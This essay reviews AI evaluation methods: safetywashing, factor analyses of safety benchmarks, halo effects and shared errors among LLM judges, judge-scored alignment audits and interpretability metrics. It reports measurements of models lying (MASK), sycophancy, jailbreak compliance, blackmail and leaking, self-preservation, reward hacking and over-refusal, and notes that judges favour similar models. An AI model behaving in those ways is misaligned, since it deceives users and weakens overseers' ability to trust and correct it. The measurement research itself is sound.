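Scores on VSI-Bench and BLINK looked unrelated until Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of general capability. Among equally capable models, those that do better on VSI-Bench's questions about video tend to do worse at comparing several images in BLINK. General capability raises both scores, which hid this trade-off.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the question to safety benchmarks. Safetywashing is their term for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. If larger models automatically score higher on a safety test, a developer can claim progress on safety just by training a larger model.

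Their capability score was the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. This component explained 70.8% of the variance in scores across 26 chat models, which ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, the first component explained 78.3%. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675 with one another.

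| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Overseeing systems more capable than the overseer | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Older tests with adversarial text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 0.82; 0.66; 0.46 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33; 0.29; −0.37 |
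| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP (three subjects) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

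The calibration figure is a correlation with MMLU accuracy rather than with the capability score. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability.

A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether its scores correlated with general capability. The correlation was −0.37 for ambiguous BBQ questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, but 0.77 for BBQ questions that do give enough. AdvGLUE is meant to measure robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and other disturbances to GLUE, an ordinary language test. The ordinary GLUE tasks already had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so the disturbances did nothing to separate robustness from capability.

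For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a common alternative to RMS calibration error, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the Brier score into the squared calibration error and the average of P(1 − P), where P is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). The Brier score can still compare two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy stays fixed.

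Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. That is right about developers' incentives, but a strong negative correlation still makes a benchmark redundant with capability. Capability predicts scores on the biosecurity part of WMDP (correlation −0.88) about as well as it predicts scores on QuALITY (0.89), as expected for a knowledge test with a reversed scale. Ren and colleagues also calculated only plain correlations with capability, not residuals, so their results can't show whether two truthfulness tests, for example, would still correlate among equally capable models.

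### Newer models and tests

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but later studies find a similar mixture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish. Its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

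Tests of refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, whereas a single capability behind all good scores would have made them refuse fewer. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove general capability, so BBQ scores may reflect reasoning in particular or just the general factor that reasoning tests share with all the others.

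Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) controlled for capability in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using MMLU and GPQA scores for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They converted scores to ranks, removed the part that capability predicted and correlated the residuals. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence of one specific trait but little evidence about safety in general. Capability correlated only 0.08 with the jailbreak results, so it could not have explained much of the agreement between the two tests.

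Wang and colleagues found that none of the safety scores they tested helped predict success at ordinary agent tasks after controlling for capability. The strongest partial correlation was −0.23. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations stronger than roughly 0.62, so weaker relationships may exist.

Among models with similar capability, safety still varied by developer. In a larger sample, among developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half in the jailbreak test. This fits the idea that safety depends on propensities (what a model tends to do) as well as capabilities (what it can do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that propensities such as risk aversion also help predict task performance among systems with similar capabilities.

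Another approach is to design the test to separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as lying when it contradicts its own belief. The test first puts each model in a situation that rewards a false claim about some fact, such as writing a misleading press statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally to establish what the model believes. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, the correlation with training computation was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty.

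The scoring may have contributed to the negative correlation. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it under this definition, and every answer that isn't a lie raises its honesty score. Less knowledgeable models therefore have fewer chances to lose points.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy on a multilingual MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and at 0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduced these correlations to −0.03 and 0.23, so most of the original correlations came from average differences between models or between languages. A model's general capability is part of the average subtracted, so these results don't show that capability is irrelevant.

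### Factor studies of safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors among eight safety benchmarks, whereas tests that measured only capability would share one. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit badly (RMSEA = 0.32), while three factors explained 77%. The first factor was refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. An average of the three would reward a model for refusing nearly everything. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to the first (correlation of 0.01).

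The third factor, called contextual harm, is less convincing. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two of the eight scored by searching for fixed strings of text. The factor may partly reflect that scoring method.

Petrova and Burden (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. One component explained 60.2% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. Only self-preservation loaded negatively, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this structure may not be stable because they tested fewer models than behaviours.

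The general alignment factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability accounts for about 52% of its variance. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.40 to 0.89, which puts the shared variance between 16% and 78%. The behaviours had a mean correlation of 0.54 with one another. If capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor, a rough calculation suggests that the typical correlation would still be about 0.33 after controlling for capability. The remaining correlation could come from similar safety training or from a bias in the one model that graded every answer.

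Comparing altered versions of a single model keeps general capability roughly constant. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts and further training to make between 73 and 89 versions of each of three models. The same three behavioural factors appeared in each model, with very similar loadings. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, are closely related, so the three results are not fully independent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much further training changed eight kinds of bad behaviour. One component explained 77.5% of the variance in these changes, for an ED of 1.63. Some common factors among safety scores therefore appear even when the models compared do not differ widely in capability.

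Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), five safety benchmarks ranked 13 models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, where judgements depend more on context.

### Objections and replies

A safety test can matter even if capability predicts its results. False medical advice is dangerous whether it comes from ignorance or dishonesty, but subtracting capability from a truthfulness score removes the part that reflects ignorance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks assess potential harm, so GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design weapons. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether any of the models is safe enough to use.

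The *Safetywashing* team's reply, in the forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, is mainly that safety researchers should work on problems that do not shrink as models become more capable, because the others will get attention anyway. The post exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. It also concedes that a high correlation with capability may mean the benchmark has failed to capture the safety property it was meant to measure. This is a reasonable case for not counting a capability-driven score as separate evidence of safety, but a weaker one for neglecting the property itself, since capability may improve it too slowly.

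A commenter on the post objected that the correlations describe past models. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability does not improve safety. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not persist, but defended them as a practical starting point, preferably measured among models trained in similar ways.

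Later evidence supports the commenter's caution. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between a model's capability and its avoidance of blackmail and leaking in a sample of 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40. The difference between the two correlations could still be due to chance.

Another commenter pointed out that correlation does not measure the size of an improvement. If scores on a safety test rise in perfect order of capability, from 50 for the weakest model to only 52 for the strongest, the correlation is 1. A new safety method that added ten points would still stand out. The author who replied agreed that the spread of scores also matters.

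Noise also makes up a larger share of residuals than of raw scores, because subtracting capability removes real variation and leaves the noise. In the example with correlations of 0.85, capability accounts for 72% of each test's variance. If another 10% is noise, that noise is 36% of the residual variance. Without the noise, the partial correlation would be 0.44 instead of 0.28. With 50 models, a partial correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.52, which is too wide to distinguish two tests that share only general capability from two that also share a substantial specific skill.

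## Several scores given by one model judge

Developers often use one judge model to give an answer separate scores for accuracy, style and safety. Because the same model grades the same answer each time, usually with the same prompt, the scores can rise and fall together even when the qualities they are meant to measure do not.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied a typical arrangement using Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The judge reads a request and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model. Its prompt lists five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion the judge writes a short justification and a verdict, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then weighs the criteria for that request and gives an overall verdict. A program converts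 all six verdicts into scores from 1 to 5.

The judge gives all six verdicts in a single reply. A language model generates each piece of its reply based on the text before it, so a harsh verdict on correctness can affect the later verdict on style. The order of the criteria also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), six judges rated texts on either four or six criteria at once. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

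In 1920, Edward Thorndike described a similar weakness in human graders. In the halo effect, a rater's overall opinion of something influences the ratings of its separate attributes. Suppose a judge scores two qualities of each answer, and each score is q + hg, where q is the quality itself, g is the judge's overall impression and h is the weight of that impression. If the two qualities and the impression are uncorrelated across answers and each has a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at h² / (1 + h²). If h = 2, the scores correlate at 0.8 even though the qualities are uncorrelated.

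A correlation of 0.8 could also reflect a real link between the qualities being scored, since a model that writes accurate answers may write complete ones too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that separates this explanation from a halo effect. A model rates one attribute of an item, first without and then with a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute. If the rating shifts towards the added description, the shift is a halo effect.

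### Criterion scores and the overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over four judges. They conclude that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. But the correlations appear to be between rankings of whole models, which ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Differences in ability that large would produce similar rankings on any sensible criteria. The prompt also creates some overlap by telling the judge that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

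They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in overall verdicts the five criterion scores explained:

| Judge | Overall verdict explained | Criterion verdicts the program could not read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 10% | 13.5% |

The program recorded unreadable verdicts as "no preference", which probably lowered some of these percentages, but not by enough to explain DeepSeek's 10%. If one dominant impression shaped all of a judge's scores, its criterion scores would predict its overall verdict very well. DeepSeek's result therefore suggests inconsistent verdicts, or verdicts based on reasons outside the rubric, more than a halo effect.

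After the scores were converted to Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that Elo hides the judges' uncertainty. Combining verdicts on 500 requests would also cancel much of the inconsistency in single verdicts. The close fit is also partly due to chance, because there were five predictors and only about a dozen models.

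The criteria are not all strongly correlated. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier study of the same benchmark, found that the style score tracked the overall score almost perfectly, while conciseness was only weakly related to it. Safety scores were nearly identical for most models, so they could have had little effect on the ranking.

Judges that sort errors into categories face a related problem. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of one reasoning failure, in which a model notices part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. This appeared to be the most common failure in all twelve models. But 50.1% of failures fit more than one category, and the procedure used a series of tests to assign each failure to just one. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common category in eleven of the twelve models.

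### Altering one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for confusion by damaging texts in one respect and checking which scores fell. They designed 18 kinds of edit and had GPT-4 apply each to 1,000 texts, such as summaries and paraphrases. GPT-3.5 then rated the original and edited versions on 11 criteria. These are the average drops for four of the edits:

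| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score three-quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score, although the grammar was still correct. Deleting a sentence should have lowered the informativeness score but barely changed it. Invented details, however, mainly affected the intended score, so the scores did distinguish between at least some of the 11 criteria. Certain faults, especially contradictions and bad grammar, still lowered nearly every score. Human annotators who checked a sample of the edits agreed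 with the intended effects in 94.4% of cases when they had detailed definitions of the criteria.

GPT-4 detected the intended faults more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was also more likely to change unrelated scores. Hu and colleagues tried instructing judges to consider only the stated criterion, to list specific problems before scoring, and to check their own ratings, but none of these instructions helped much overall.

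### Comparisons with human raters

Those judges are now old, and some newer ones separate criteria better. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges distinguished four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers' four scores nearly all measured a single quality. The judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, though, so they may not have been drawing the same distinctions.

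*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in 12 judges that scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so Sunkavalli removed the effects of the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill before correlating the scores. The average correlation was 0.26, with judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, so a judge that rated an essay unusually well on one skill tended to do so on the others.

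An initial comparison with trained human raters, who had marked different essays in English, suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays as the humans, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same essays, but it may be biased against the humans. Eleven of the 13 raters were language models, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the models' shared opinion. A human who consistently disagreed with that opinion about an essay would appear to have a strong halo. The humans' figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the model judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

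### Separate calls and human anchors

The simplest remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that one score cannot influence the next. When Sunkavalli did this with six judges, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for the same reason.

Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring each criterion separately. The scores changed dramatically but the rankings of models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that scoring all the criteria together was not the cause of the problem. Stable rankings are weak evidence for this, because real differences in ability would keep the rankings stable even if joint scoring were the cause. But scoring criteria separately is clearly not a complete solution, since Hu and colleagues' judges rated one criterion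 per prompt and still lowered grammaticality scores for factual contradictions.

Human anchors, examples that people have already scored, mainly correct for how harsh or lenient a judge is. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points in their average marks on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adjusting each judge's average to match 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. This adjustment cannot remove a halo because it leaves the correlations between scores unchanged. Repeating the same call to a judge and averaging the results made scores more stable but no more accurate.

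Anchors are also limited by their labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that rules that ignored the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore agree with many of those labels without assessing that quality.

### Overlapping errors in panels

Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but only if the others do not share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

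When two judges tend to make the same errors, their agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right, even if each judge is as accurate as before. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer on 64% of questions and on a wrong one on 1.3%, so an agreed answer is wrong 2% of the time. Now suppose each is still wrong on 20% of questions, but they are both wrong on 12% and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer on 72% of questions and on a wrong one on 7.2%, so an agreed answer is wrong 9% of the time.

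Better models do not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

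Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of answers. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.19, or a little under 0.5. Goel and colleagues apply the same principle to the probabilities that models assign to each option.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend, because they make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors.

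Shared errors also bias a judge towards models that resemble it, since it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. When the researchers controlled for accuracy across 39 models, every judge still tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

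#### Choosing judges and weighting votes

Choosing judges from different developers sometimes makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to label products and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Together, the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's panel of nine, the difference between within-family and between-family correlations was much smaller, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families.

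Hossain and colleagues got more benefit from mixing strong and weak models. The errors of leading models from different developers correlated at about 0.42, but their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons. A panel of three leading models scored 68.0% on the same set, although it beat the mixed panel on the general test set.

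More elaborate voting rules have achieved little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their typical mistakes, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a hypothetical panel of independent judges. On one dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%, but identifying that judge requires trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose a voting rule using a small trusted sample, and it chose an ordinary majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

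Some overlap is unavoidable because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated panels of ten human annotators by drawing labels independently for each item from the recorded human answers. These panels had an effective number of only 4.0 to 5.8, so ten is not a realistic target.

### Judge-scored alignment audits

Audits of model behaviour combine several of these problems. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rate eight aspects of the auditor's behaviour in a single reply, then averaged the two judges' scores. Averaging does not remove a halo effect that both judges share. Opus 5 also declined to rate 126 of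 the 893 transcripts, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, so those topics usually had only one judge.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different developers to score audits of coding agents. The judges agreed moderately well about harmful behaviour, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha was at most 0.15 for the realism of the scenarios. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the realism scores, since alpha can be low even when judges differ by only a point or so. Whatever the cause, the realism scores were of little use for distinguishing transcripts.

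Agreement among judges about a transcript also does not show that the audit measured the target's usual behaviour. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from a related benchmark, the average score for reward hacking (using unintended workarounds to complete a task) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 for one pair of auditor and target. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase seen across the four pairs. All three judges read the same audit transcripts, so adding more judges would not have revealed how much the scores depended on the auditor's instructions.

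Repeated audits can be dependent too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 audits for each of several ways of filtering training data, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. The audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be similar, so the audits were not 1,500 independent observations. The study therefore compared methods on matching scenarios and accounted for this clustering. The new filtering method scored 0.12 points better than randomly discarding half the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

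## Interpretability metrics tested where the better answer is known

Evaluators can check a judge model's verdicts against trusted answers, but interpretability researchers seldom have such answers because nobody knows in advance which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. To get round this, researchers in several recent studies ran controlled experiments on candidates whose relative quality they could establish separately, such as a working circuit and a damaged copy, and checked which candidate each metric ranked higher.

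### Three scores for one circuit

A circuit is faithful if it preserves the model's output when researchers replace the signals from everything outside it. The replacements can be signals recorded on another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts (mean replacement) or zeros.

One of the three scores that Geng and colleagues computed is the KL divergence between the intact model's output probabilities p and the circuit's output probabilities q, averaged over prompts:

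KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)), summed over the possible outputs y

A lower value is better. The other two scores are margins. Probability difference is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Logit difference is the mean logit of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. A logit is the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3. Circuit A gives the right answer 0.95 and circuit B gives it 0.6. B is closer to the model, with a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.32, but A has the larger margin, by 0.90 to 0.20 in probability and by 2.94 to 0.41 in logits. KL divergence and the margins can therefore rank circuits differently. The two margins have less scope to disagree with each other, because with only two possible answers each determines the other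 on any one prompt.

### How often the scores favoured the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained models, mainly GPT-2 small, with circuits that earlier researchers had identified. One of these circuits picks the right person's name to complete a sentence. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small semi-synthetic models that contain a known circuit. For each pair, the better circuit was the one whose answers more often matched the intact model's on 100 fresh prompts. (For one task, which asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, any later year counted as a match.)

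In one experiment, the researchers damaged the known circuits by swapping some of their components for others. Larger swaps generally lowered the match rate, as expected if the match rate reflects quality. In the name task, it fell from 99% for the original circuit to an average of 48% when they swapped three-quarters of the connections. With resampling, KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 6.1% for logit difference and 5.2% for probability difference.

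The errors were more frequent in pairs of circuits found by the same search algorithm:

| Models | Replacement signals | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Another prompt's | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Pretrained | Averages | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Pretrained | Zeros | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| InterpBench | Another prompt's | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
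| InterpBench | Averages | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| InterpBench | Zeros | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

These percentages understate the problem because they include pairs with equal match rates, which no score could get wrong. These ties make up about 15% of the comparisons in pretrained models. Without them, KL divergence with zeros was wrong 49% of the time, about as often as random guessing. Some of the difference between rows may be an artefact, because the match rate itself came from runs with resampling, which favours scores that also use resampling.

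The three scores can have similar error rates yet fail on different pairs. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with 180 damaged versions, using zeros as replacements. KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 129 comparisons, and the match rates in those cases differed by an average of 61 points. Logit difference made only 13 errors and probability difference 15. The pattern reversed in the name task, where KL divergence made 7 errors in 180 comparisons and the two margin scores made 142 and 143. A majority vote of the three would have been wrong in at least 105 of those 180 comparisons.

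### When all three scores agree

The paper's counts also show how often the scores failed together. There were 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search algorithms in pretrained models, counting each pair once for each type of replacement. KL divergence failed on 4,618, logit difference on 4,334 and probability difference on 4,674. All three failed on 1,354. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been

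15,948 × 0.290 × 0.272 × 0.293 ≈ 370

The observed number is nearly four times that. But pooling all the tasks exaggerates the dependence, because some combinations of task and replacement are hard for every score. Repeating the calculation for each combination of task, search algorithm and replacement raises the expected number to about 560. Removing the tied pairs as well would bring it to roughly 800, if the ties were spread evenly. Several hundred joint failures would still be unexplained.

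Errors in the match rate could account for some of the joint failures. The fresh prompts gave about 300 answers per circuit on some tasks, so a lead of one or two answers may be luck. If luck put a pair in the wrong order, three correct scores would be counted as failures. The median gap in match rate among the 1,354 joint failures was only one point. However, the gap was at least five points in 144 of them, and in 2,378 of the 5,809 joint failures among deliberately damaged circuits in the same models. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these larger gaps.

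Agreement among the three scores was useful evidence, but weaker than it would have been if the scores were independent. When all three favoured the same circuit and the match rates differed, they were right in 5,220 of 6,574 cases, or 79%. Each score alone was right about 66% of the time, and three independent scores with that accuracy would have been right 88% of the time when they agreed.

Unanimity was barely useful in InterpBench, where unanimous scores were right 80% of the time and probability difference alone was right about 76% of the time. KL divergence was also wrong on 85% of the pairs that probability difference got wrong, so it was a poor check on those errors. In pretrained models that figure was 42%, not far above KL divergence's overall error rate of 34% on untied pairs. The two metrics were therefore close to duplicates in InterpBench but fairly distinct in pretrained models.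 These percentages are descriptive, since many pairs share a circuit and are not independent observations.

### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues suspect that the replaced signals, which affect all three scores, can favour a circuit that tolerates unfamiliar inputs over one that captures what the model normally does. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that KL divergence had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair, and counted a selection as a success if it corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts and then on the second. They found a successful selection for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible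 groups of connections was enough, typically a single group of 17 connections.

The experiment shows convincingly that signals outside a circuit can determine how it ranks. It is weaker evidence that the intact model's signals specifically correct the ranking. Many of the pairs were close, and with 50 attempts almost any disturbance might produce a reversal that holds on new prompts. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. It would also help to know how many correct rankings the same search could overturn. Because they scored the restored circuits only with KL divergence, they did not directly test whether the same fault explains the joint failures.

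### Auditing SAEBench

Sparse autoencoders pose a harder problem, because there is no list of the features that a real language model uses. An SAE's learned directions are called latents, and a latent fires when the SAE uses it for a given activation. Ideally, each latent would correspond to one meaningful feature of the text. The suite SAEBench tests for this indirectly, alongside the reconstruction metrics:

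| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier to recognise a concept, such as French text, from only a few latents |
| sae-probes | Do the same on 113 datasets instead of five, with more careful fitting |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data in which all the doctors are male, delete the latents linked to gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears |
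| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents most important for recognising one profession, and compare the damage with that to other professions |
| Automated interpretation | Have one language model describe when a latent fires and another predict its firing from the description |
| RAVEL | Try to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others |

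Chanin audited these tests in three ways. The first measured random noise by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, which should give the same score. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes (with five latents) and 0.5% for automated interpretation. It was 4.4% for SCR and 39% for TPP at their standard setting, which deletes ten latents. The mean TPP score was only 0.025, and by Chanin's formula, two SAEs' TPP scores would have to differ by about 0.04 before one run of each could reliably distinguish them.

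Chanin also tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests deleted 50 or more latents. Someone who used only those two tests would have seen both scores indicate that training made the SAEs worse. This agreement is not surprising, since both tests delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier.

In principle, longer training could damage the property that those tests measure. Synthetic data allow a more direct check. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. To measure each SAE's quality, the audit matched its learned directions to the true ones and averaged the cosines of the matched pairs. These are the Spearman correlations between each test and that measure:

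| Test | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

TPP was useless at its standard setting of ten. At that setting, SCR had a higher correlation than one version of sparse probing, but it gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data, although Chanin calculated each of those figures from only five SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either TPP or SCR. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so the audit could not check them against known features.

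### Scrambled and random SAEs

An SAE's encoder determines which latents fire, and its decoder gives each latent a direction. Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired at the usual times but added the wrong vector. A second control had random weights and a threshold that made about as many latents fire as in the original.

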